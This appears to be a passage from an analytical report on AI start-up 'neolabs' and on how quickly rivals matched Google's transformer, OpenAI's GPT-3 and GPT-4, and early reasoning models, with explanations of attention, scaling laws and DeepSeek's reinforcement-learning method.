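Leonis counts $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 neolabs, only 16 of which have disclosed any revenue. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives a total of $40 billion for more than 40 companies. Much of Leonis's total has little to do with replacing the methods behind today's language models, because it includes makers of humanoid robots, companies looking for new drugs and materials, and defence contractors. Leonis puts 60 of the 119, with 60% of the money, in a group whose ideas are both expensive to test and slow to earn revenue. A firm that answers to existing customers would find this kind of research hardest to justify.

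Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, is betting that it can train models with much less data and compute. It is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation, with no product on sale. A co-founder said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. A gain of that size would be valuable but far too small to be a paradigm shift, though a method that learned as much from a hundredth of the data might be one.

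Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is betting against language models altogether. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before he left to start the company, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI is therefore building "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world. Of the three bets, this one comes closest to Christensen's pattern. Its first users might be robot makers, and people who pay for a chatbot might see no reason to want it for years. Flapping Airplanes' bet fits the pattern much less well, because every frontier developer already wants cheaper training.

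Discovery Loop hasn't committed to a particular architecture. Jeff Dean, who left Google, started it in August 2026 with three co-founders to automate experimentation. Its AI agents run experiments, study the results and use them to improve its models and choose what to try next. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports the company's statement that 43 people have run more than 5,000 of these loops, and that it has begun showing early results to a few companies. The number of loops doesn't show how much any of them improved a model, or whether a frontier developer with more compute could have done the same.

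Outsiders have little information about neolabs' progress. Leonis notes that neolabs reach technical milestones but keep most of them private, and that one company's milestones can seldom be compared with another's. Neolabs have no equivalent of the series of clinical trials that a biotechnology start-up must pass, which lets investors revalue the company after each one. No neolab has yet published a result that others can check against the standard recipe at the same cost, so there is still little evidence on whether newcomers find the next method first.

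### What the valuations measure

The large valuations don't fill this gap, because they reflect what investors will pay for a chance of success. Suppose a neolab will be worth $100 billion if its idea works and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring the years of waiting and later investors' shares, a price of $6 billion makes sense if the chance of success is 6%. If a larger company would pay $2 billion for the staff after a failure, a chance of about 4% is enough. An investor can therefore pay $6 billion while thinking a reset is very unlikely.

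Start-up valuations also move without any technical news. Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, sought a valuation of $50 billion in late 2025, about four times its previous one, though little had publicly changed in its research. The deal fell through. Safe Superintelligence reached $32 billion without a public roadmap. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, attribute this to the people it had hired and the goal it was pursuing, rather than to anything it had demonstrated. Leonis adds that a high valuation helps a start-up hire, because its shares can then compete with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a large developer may pay to keep a senior researcher. The firms cited here all invest in AI companies, and Radical Ventures, where Kotite and Rosenberg are partners, was a lead investor in Discovery Loop. These investments give them reasons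 to be enthusiastic, so their doubts about the evidence are more credible.

Even a neolab that finds an important method may not displace an incumbent. In the earlier example, a newcomer with a minor invention earns 40 by competing, and the incumbent would pay up to 60 to avoid that. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off. Gilbert and Newbery's model ruled out such bargains, but AI companies make them. Leonis cites Inflection, Adept and Character as neolabs that couldn't continue alone but whose teams were still valuable to larger companies. It cites Prior Labs, which SAP bought, as a neolab whose research succeeded. The owner of a drastic invention has less reason to sell, unless it needs complementary assets such as a very large cluster. Incumbents can also buy a stake early. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, has invested in Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia owns part of 34 of the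 119 companies on Leonis's list.

Rivals may copy a new method. *The AI Neolab Wild West*, from the venture investor NEA, claims that developers of freely downloadable models have reproduced every architectural advance of the last three years, and that the next one is unlikely to restore anyone's lead. Its examples include mixture-of-experts, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, and ways of handling longer documents. These were changes to transformer language models, which every developer already knew how to build and train. A method that required different skills and machines could take much longer to copy.

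## How the transformer passed from Google to its rivals

The transformer is a better test of how quickly rivals copy a new design than mixture-of-experts, because it replaced the network design most language researchers then used. Google had it to itself for only a few weeks. It filed a provisional patent application on 23 May 2017, and its researchers published their paper on 12 June and released working code a week later. Yet OpenAI took a year to build its first GPT model on the design, and more than five years passed before ChatGPT brought it to a mass audience.

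### From one word at a time to all at once

Before 2017, many of the best translation systems were recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. It computes each new state from the previous state and the current word, so it can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. AI chips can do thousands of calculations at once, but much of that capacity goes unused when each step depends on the one before.

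Recurrent networks also have difficulty connecting distant words. In the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", only the last word shows that the bank is a riverbank, and a recurrent network must process every word in between to link the two. Uszkoreit (2017) used this example in *Transformer* to explain the alternative he and his colleagues at Google had built. Their network compares "bank" with every other word in a single step.

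The technique is self-attention, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave its exact form. The network stores each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by three matrices whose entries it learns in training. The results are the word's query, key and value. Multiplying one word's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first, and the value is what the second word then contributes. For all the words at once, the formula is

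Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row for each word's query, key and value. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the score of every word against every other. Each query and key has length d_k, which was 64 in the original model. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each word a new vector, the weighted average of all the values. For example, if "bank" has a scaled score of 2 against "river" and 0 against two other words, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so "river" gets 79% of the weight and the other two words share the rest.

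Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a useful range. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score's typical size before the division is √d_k, or 8 here. The designers suspected that scores much larger than this would put nearly all the weight on one word and that the network would then learn very slowly because small changes to its parameters would hardly affect the weights.

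Within each layer of a transformer, a chip can process all the words at once, because no word's calculation has to wait for another's. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For n words with vectors of length d, a self-attention layer needs roughly n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d². When d is 512, the self-attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as the recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word document. The gain in speed also applies mainly to training, when the whole text is available from the start, because a transformer still writes one word at a time.

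Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. In the table, GNMT is Google's earlier system, ConvS2S is a rival design without recurrence, and an ensemble combines several models.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
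|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German, the small transformer beat every earlier system, using less than a twentieth of the compute of the best one. It did much worse against earlier systems on French, where only the large model set a record. That record is slightly uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues give the score as 41.8 in their abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text, and 41.0 would put the large model below both ensembles.

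The larger of the original transformer models took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight graphics chips. Many university departments could have afforded that, so the cost of compute did not at first keep rivals from using Google's invention.

### What OpenAI did with a published method

Google made the transformer even easier to copy by including it in Tensor2Tensor, a free software library. Kaiser (2017) reported in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* that a small transformer scored 24.9 on translation into German after a day of training on a single chip, compared with 24.6 for GNMT after a day on 96 chips.

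The next big step took a year because somebody had to see that the transformer was useful for much more than translation, not because information was lacking. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief researcher, knew the Google team and suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea. In June 2018 they presented the first GPT model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on each task they wanted it to do. Other researchers had tried this two-stage approach with LSTMs. With the transformer, one general model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests.

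Even GPT's version of the architecture came from Google. It used only the half of the original transformer that generates text. Radford and colleagues credited that design to *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018), which a Google team had published five months earlier. OpenAI's contribution was to choose a general training task and show how widely the result applied.

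Google responded within four months. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the words in a text and trained a transformer to recover them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT could use only the words that came before. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and GPT scored 72.8. The largest BERT had about three times as many parameters as GPT, but a version the same size as GPT also scored higher, by 79.6 to 75.1 on a slightly different average. That version was trained on English Wikipedia and books, whereas GPT was trained only on books, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using the words on both sides. Google gave away BERT's code and trained models too.

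The two lines of work then separated. Models that fill gaps are good at analysing text, and Google started using BERT in its search engine in 2019. OpenAI kept enlarging its next-word predictor, which could write, and eventually produced GPT-3 and GPT-4. GLUE scores in late 2018 made OpenAI's design look weaker than Google's, but they measured how well a model understood existing text, so they gave little idea of what a much larger GPT could do.

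### The patent and the inventors

In July 2020, the US patent office granted Google a patent based on the application of May 2017, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020). One commenter in the online discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* says that Google's patent covers only models with both halves of the original transformer, which would exclude GPT. This seems to be wrong about the 2020 patent, because its first claim covers a generating half with self-attention and doesn't require the other half. Google also applied for a patent on the generating half alone, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020).

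Google has apparently never sued anyone over the transformer. Stanford Law School's *Google LLC*, a list of patent lawsuits, includes only one in which Google asserted its own patents, against the speaker maker Sonos. The list wouldn't include private demands for licence fees, so it is weaker evidence about whether Google made any. Google filed its original patent application on the transformer mainly to strengthen its position if others sued it. A lawsuit might have failed anyway, since American courts generally reject patents on abstract algorithms. Google doesn't seem to have sought the exclusive ownership that economic models of patent races assume.

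All eight inventors of the transformer left Google, but most left too late for their departures to explain how the method spread. Illia Polosukhin left before the paper came out. Aidan Gomez, a former intern, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019, after GPT and BERT existed. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped start Adept in 2021, and Noam Shazeer left Google that October and co-founded Character.AI. Jakob Uszkoreit founded a biotechnology company, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Llion Jones left last, in July 2023, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives.

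Their start-ups are a good test of whether inventing a new paradigm is enough to reach the frontier. The column put the companies' combined value at $4.1 billion in 2023, a large sum for the founders but a tiny fraction of Google's value. None of them has become a frontier developer. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal, and in 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, the company Vaswani and Parmar started after Adept. The founders probably understood the transformer as well as anyone, but by the time most of them left Google, many other people understood it well enough, and money for large training runs was harder to find than that expertise.

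### Why Google didn't launch the first popular chatbot

Google had chatbots long before ChatGPT. In early 2020 it announced Meena, which was trained on 8.5 times as much data as OpenAI's GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) that Shazeer wanted to open Meena to the public but couldn't get approval. Frustration with such controls contributed to his departure in 2021.

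A later Google chatbot, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper its developers published ten months before ChatGPT appeared, reports that larger models held better conversations, but that size alone did less to make their answers safe or factually sound. The developers therefore trained a filter to screen out harmful replies and taught the model to consult outside sources such as a search system and a calculator. Google's researchers took errors seriously, though this doesn't prove that errors were the reason executives held the product back.

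Google also had a very profitable search business, which a chatbot that answered questions directly might have damaged. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* reports that Google saw ChatGPT as a potential threat to its dominance in search. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and the company released a rival, Bard, in March 2023. Nobody had solved the problem of factual errors in those four months, but Google changed course, as the replacement effect would predict, because waiting no longer protected search once a competitor had launched.

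The timing also fits a more innocent explanation, that executives had been worried only about errors and ChatGPT's popularity could have reassured them that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2023 that an earlier launch might not have worked as well, and that Google could do more after people had seen how such a product worked. Both motives would have held Google back before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and weakened afterwards, so the timing can't show which was stronger.

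Neither motive explains why OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google built a similar model, since Google could have trained one without selling it. The way Google organised its research probably mattered more. Former employees told the Bloomberg columnist that ideas had to pass through several layers of management, and that Google Brain, the division that did much of the work on the transformer, lacked a clear direction. Polosukhin said that Google wouldn't pursue an idea unless it promised to become a billion-dollar business. By one estimate, the company had 7,133 people working on AI in 2023, when OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers.

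David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before leading language-model research at Google, blamed Google's failure to make GPT-3 on how it allocated compute. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a summary of an interview with him, identifies the problem as an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace". If many researchers each control a small share of the chips, anyone whose project needs a large share has to persuade many of them. OpenAI was small enough for a few leaders to decide to commit that much compute to one project.

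People disagree about whether Google understood the transformer's importance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubted that anyone there had realised what the paper meant. Uszkoreit said that its importance was evident to the team, and that Google could have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. Neither is neutral, since Altman ran a rival company and Uszkoreit was defending his own team. Shazeer's proposal, made around the time the paper came out, is better evidence. He wanted Google to abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead, which even Kaiser, his co-author, thought was ridiculous. At least one person at Google had seen how far scaling might go, but he couldn't get the company to act on it.

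The delay therefore seems to have had different causes at different times. Until about 2020, too few people who controlled compute believed in very large models. By 2022 Google had LaMDA, but some mixture of caution and concern for its search business kept Google from releasing it. Unlike Kasper, Google understood the new technology and already had a working chatbot, so it could change course quickly once it had a reason to.

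### How Google returned to the frontier

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, and in December it released the first of its Gemini models. Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that many people had been thinking about very general models before Gemini began. The merger addressed the problem Luan had described by putting the two laboratories' people and compute behind one project. Shazeer became a co-leader when he returned in 2024, and 虎嗅网 credits him with leading Gemini to parity with ChatGPT on several tests. Google is again one of the frontier developers.

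Google already had most of what it needed for this recovery. It had two large groups of experienced researchers and its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Uszkoreit's 2017 article had named among the chips that excel at parallel work. OpenAI had to get much of its compute from Microsoft. Profits from search paid for Google's training runs and hiring, and Google could offer the finished models to people who already used its search engine and Android phones.

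It's hard to say how much each asset contributed, but chips and money were probably the most difficult to replace. Google could pay to bring back a researcher it had lost, while Character.AI couldn't keep up with the frontier even when it had that researcher. Google had both the invention and the complementary assets, unlike EMI with its CAT scanner. It waited too long to use them together, but still had them when it did.

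### The departures of 2026

On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google again, this time to lead research on architectures at OpenAI. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). 虎嗅网 attributes his departure largely to bureaucracy, saying that even after his return, new chat products needed reviews by several departments, which could take months.

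Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, which meant Google had lost two of Gemini's leaders within about two months.

These moves may spread knowledge that rivals couldn't get from the 2017 paper. Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. The transformer's history supports this, since the team's model had only matched the best LSTM systems before Shazeer joined, and it pulled ahead after he rewrote the code. But replacing recurrence with self-attention was Uszkoreit's idea, and Shazeer got involved only because he overheard colleagues discussing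 it in a corridor. Shazeer is a very good architect, and hiring him may improve OpenAI's chances of finding a successor to the transformer without making it likely that he will find one there.

Several of the transformer's inventors want a successor. At a panel NVIDIA hosted in 2024, Gomez said the world needs something better. Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and the transformer to internal combustion. He thought an industrial revolution would have been possible with steam alone, but more painful.

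Google invented the transformer but gained no lasting lead from it, though it wasn't displaced either. The largest change in the ranking was the rise of OpenAI, which had two advantages that a newcomer today can't count on. Google had published the method in full, with code, and training a frontier model was still cheap. The first GPT had only about 110 million parameters, so a small company could afford to try an unproven idea at the largest scale anyone was then using for that kind of model. A neolab that worked out how to use the next architecture would have to raise far more money to do the same.

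## How rivals caught up with GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's next big advance was GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. GPT-3 was the same general kind of transformer as the first GPT, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of about 110 million. Users could type in a few examples of a task, and GPT-3 would often do that task without further training. OpenAI had decided to spend far more on a design that was already public, and in January 2020 its researchers had published their reasons for expecting this to work.

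### Scale as a method

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one). If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. When they gave each model enough text and chose its size well, the loss fell as a power of compute:

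L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C_c is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But small reductions in loss can greatly improve a model's predictions. At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 2.66, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 7%. At GPT-3's training compute, which is about 3,600 times larger, the loss is 1.76 and the probability is 17%.

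The details of the design mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggested that researchers would gain more from making a network bigger than from refining its shape. They could also use the formula to estimate the gain before paying for the larger network.

Scaling changed the training method but kept the same architecture. Developers began training one very large general model instead of training a smaller model and then adjusting it for each task. Scaling was a paradigm shift because a developer that kept to the older practice at its usual cost could no longer compete.

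The formula did not guarantee that a very large model would be worth its cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local fits to data, because the slope differs between experiments. A low loss also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, calls this mix of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical. In early 2020, a reader of the scaling paper could have forecast GPT-3's loss fairly well without knowing whether it could write working software. Well-informed people could reasonably doubt that the experiment was worth tens of millions of dollars.

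### Nine models and how long they took

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, investigates how other developers caught up with GPT-3. It covers nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required that a model be trained to predict text using at least 10^23 FLOP and that it use its whole network to process every piece of text. He included the other two, which were weaker, because they seemed to be failed attempts to build something similar. Cottier used public documents and consulted about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Many of his figures are best guesses, often with ranges that span a factor of ten.

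He also searched more widely for models of this kind. The table combines the main models from his case studies and his search.

| Model | Developer | Produced (often estimated) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | Possibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | Better |
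| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Much better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | Probably better |

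DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. However, Meta let researchers apply to download it, whereas OpenAI let people use GPT-3 only through its own servers.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepMind's seven months are counted to the end of Gopher's training and Meta's 23 months to publication. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, a year after training it. Cottier guesses, with little confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing it. If so, DeepMind was about 14 months behind, counting from the end of GPT-3's training to the end of Gopher's.

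DeepMind also built on earlier work. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the company began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier considers DeepMind's Gopher an unusually fast case.

Replication was much cheaper than the original work, as Cottier's estimates show. The ranges in brackets are those he was 90% confident about.

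| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 chips that OpenAI used. By 2022 Meta could also use Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia for spreading a large model across many chips. DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws would have cut the cost by about another two-thirds, but it was published in March 2022, too late for Meta to use.

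### What held the others back

Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. On average, a project's compute cost about 16 times as much as its staff's salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Developers could find most of the ideas they needed in published papers. Publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up other developers, ahead of donated compute and free software.

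EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, was founded to replicate GPT-3 but didn't have enough compute. A cloud company, CoreWeave, gave it free use of chips, but only enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work on that model, thought there was a 40–50% chance that his team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because a larger training run would have brought problems that the team hadn't yet met.

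Skill and money can partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, he estimated, a team of four could have done it if its members had two years' combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. He found no comparable model that a university, a very small company or a government laboratory had built alone. BLOOM came closest. The start-up Hugging Face organised the open collaboration that built it, and French state agencies supplied about $3 million of compute.

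DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier found that they lacked the conviction that large language models would be useful and would keep improving predictably with scale. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to build such a model before OpenAI did, but that she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Google's PaLM came about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. The way Google allocated its chips, which David Luan blamed, may also have contributed to the delay.

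Records of earlier training runs support Cottier's finding. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used more than 10^23 FLOP on its Go-playing systems in 2017, and Google trained its chatbot Meena at a similar scale before GPT-3. Both amounts were within a small factor of GPT-3's training compute, so neither company needed a new kind of data centre to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did.

The evidence about what people believed is weaker, because it rests on a few conversations. Turc also said that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. If that is right, these companies would have started scaling fairly soon anyway, and OpenAI's better judgement gave it only a temporary advantage over rivals with enough compute.

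### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while the best model from any other developer, Google's Flan-PaLM, scored 75.2%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 67%, compared with 26.2% for the best outside language model. A separate system solved 65.8%, but it was built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

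OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains almost nothing about how to build the model. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, and how it assembled the data, citing competition and safety. Cottier had estimated a 70% chance that leading developers would become more secretive, and OpenAI did so within months.

OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. It also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals deciding whether to pay for a much larger model now knew that loss had kept falling predictably with compute up to GPT-4's scale.

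GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year before another developer's model passed it, and Epoch AI has not found a longer lead since. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with an MMLU score of 90.0%, but that score relied on sampling 32 worked answers to each question. Under the same conditions as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% under those conditions in March 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1, released that July, was the first model at about GPT-4's level that anyone could download. Mistral, a French start-up, came close with its Large model in February 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI reached a similar level with Grok-2 in August.

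Meta took 23 months to publish a match for GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had described, and only 16 to publish one for GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had kept secret. The shorter time doesn't show that secrecy was a weak defence, because other conditions had changed too. ChatGPT had revealed a huge market, so by 2023 rivals no longer needed persuading to build such models, and investors were eager to pay for their chips. GPT-4 might have stayed ahead for even less time if OpenAI had published how it built the model.

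For GPT-3, Cottier estimated that publishing all the settings researchers choose before training, such as how fast a model learns, saves a replicator about 8% of its compute costs. If OpenAI had also released its training code, Meta might have saved two weeks and EleutherAI two months. These figures are guesses, but the time savings are small compared with how long both groups took. The most valuable information was that a very large model worked, which OpenAI couldn't hide while selling access to GPT-4.

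### Who could pay for the next model

Anthropic had less to learn than any other newcomer. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei all co-wrote the scaling-laws paper at OpenAI in 2020, and by early 2022 they were publishing from Anthropic. They already believed in scaling and knew how to do it, but they needed money. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion.

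Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, where they had worked on large language models. They got close to GPT-4 in less than a year but didn't overtake it, and they had far less money than Anthropic. xAI spent heavily on chips and got further. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.1 on the Epoch AI index, level with OpenAI's o3, but less than a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, though it labels this estimate speculative.

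Google and Meta could pay for large training runs with money from their existing businesses. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. Before Llama 3.1, the two largest models in Epoch AI's database were Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4.

OpenAI succeeded even though Google was far richer and could have paid GPT-3's estimated $49 million cost many times over. This counts against the common view that scaling entrenches whoever has the most capital, because capital mattered only once a developer had decided to spend it on one model.

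But OpenAI was small mainly in staff and revenue, and it had a rich partner before GPT-3 succeeded. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper, and helped provide the compute for GPT-3. OpenAI soon needed more support from Microsoft. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest more, reportedly $10 billion.

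Scaling kept out developers who couldn't raise large sums, but it didn't protect incumbents from newcomers who could. EleutherAI lacked that funding and fell behind after GPT-3. Anthropic and xAI, both founded after GPT-3's release, reached the frontier with billions of dollars from investors. Scaling may even have helped some newcomers raise money, because founders could show investors a curve that predicted how much a larger model would improve.

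Raising a lot of money didn't always keep a newcomer independent. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and in March 2024 released a model that performed close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it was hiring two of Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed them.

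## How rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models

By the middle of 2024, several developers had caught up with GPT-4. OpenAI moved ahead again on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The improvement came from a new stage of training, not from a much larger network. Within ten weeks, a rival's model did about as well as o1-preview on some mathematics tests. Within about four months, two rivals had come close to o1, the stronger successor to o1-preview.

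### How trial and error teaches a model to reason

A language model that has only been pre-trained can sometimes solve a hard problem by writing out the steps. Developers use reinforcement learning to make it do this more reliably. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program checks every final answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a sum or with code that must pass tests.

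OpenAI has never published its algorithm, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage", which compares its reward, r, with the rewards of the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

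If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a weak base model can't learn from hard problems it never solves.

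To update the model, the algorithm maximises the average over all the answers of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

Here ρ is the updated model's probability of giving an answer, divided by the old model's. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 adds at most 2.08 to the total, however much more likely the model makes it. This stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much, although DeepSeek set a much looser limit. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. An older method, PPO, estimates advantages with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek avoided the second network by using the group's average.

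DeepSeek first created R1-Zero by applying this method to its V3 base model without showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million. The answers also became much longer, although nobody had told the model to write more. The word "wait", which often marks where the model reconsiders part of its reasoning, was rare early in training but became common after step 8,000.

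Longer answers help because a language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. By writing more, it can do more calculation and build on results it has written down. It can also correct a mistake or switch approaches when one isn't working. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, explains this as a kind of search within the text. Developers can also use compute to generate many separate answers to the same question. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one answer per question, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring system ranked 1,000 answers.

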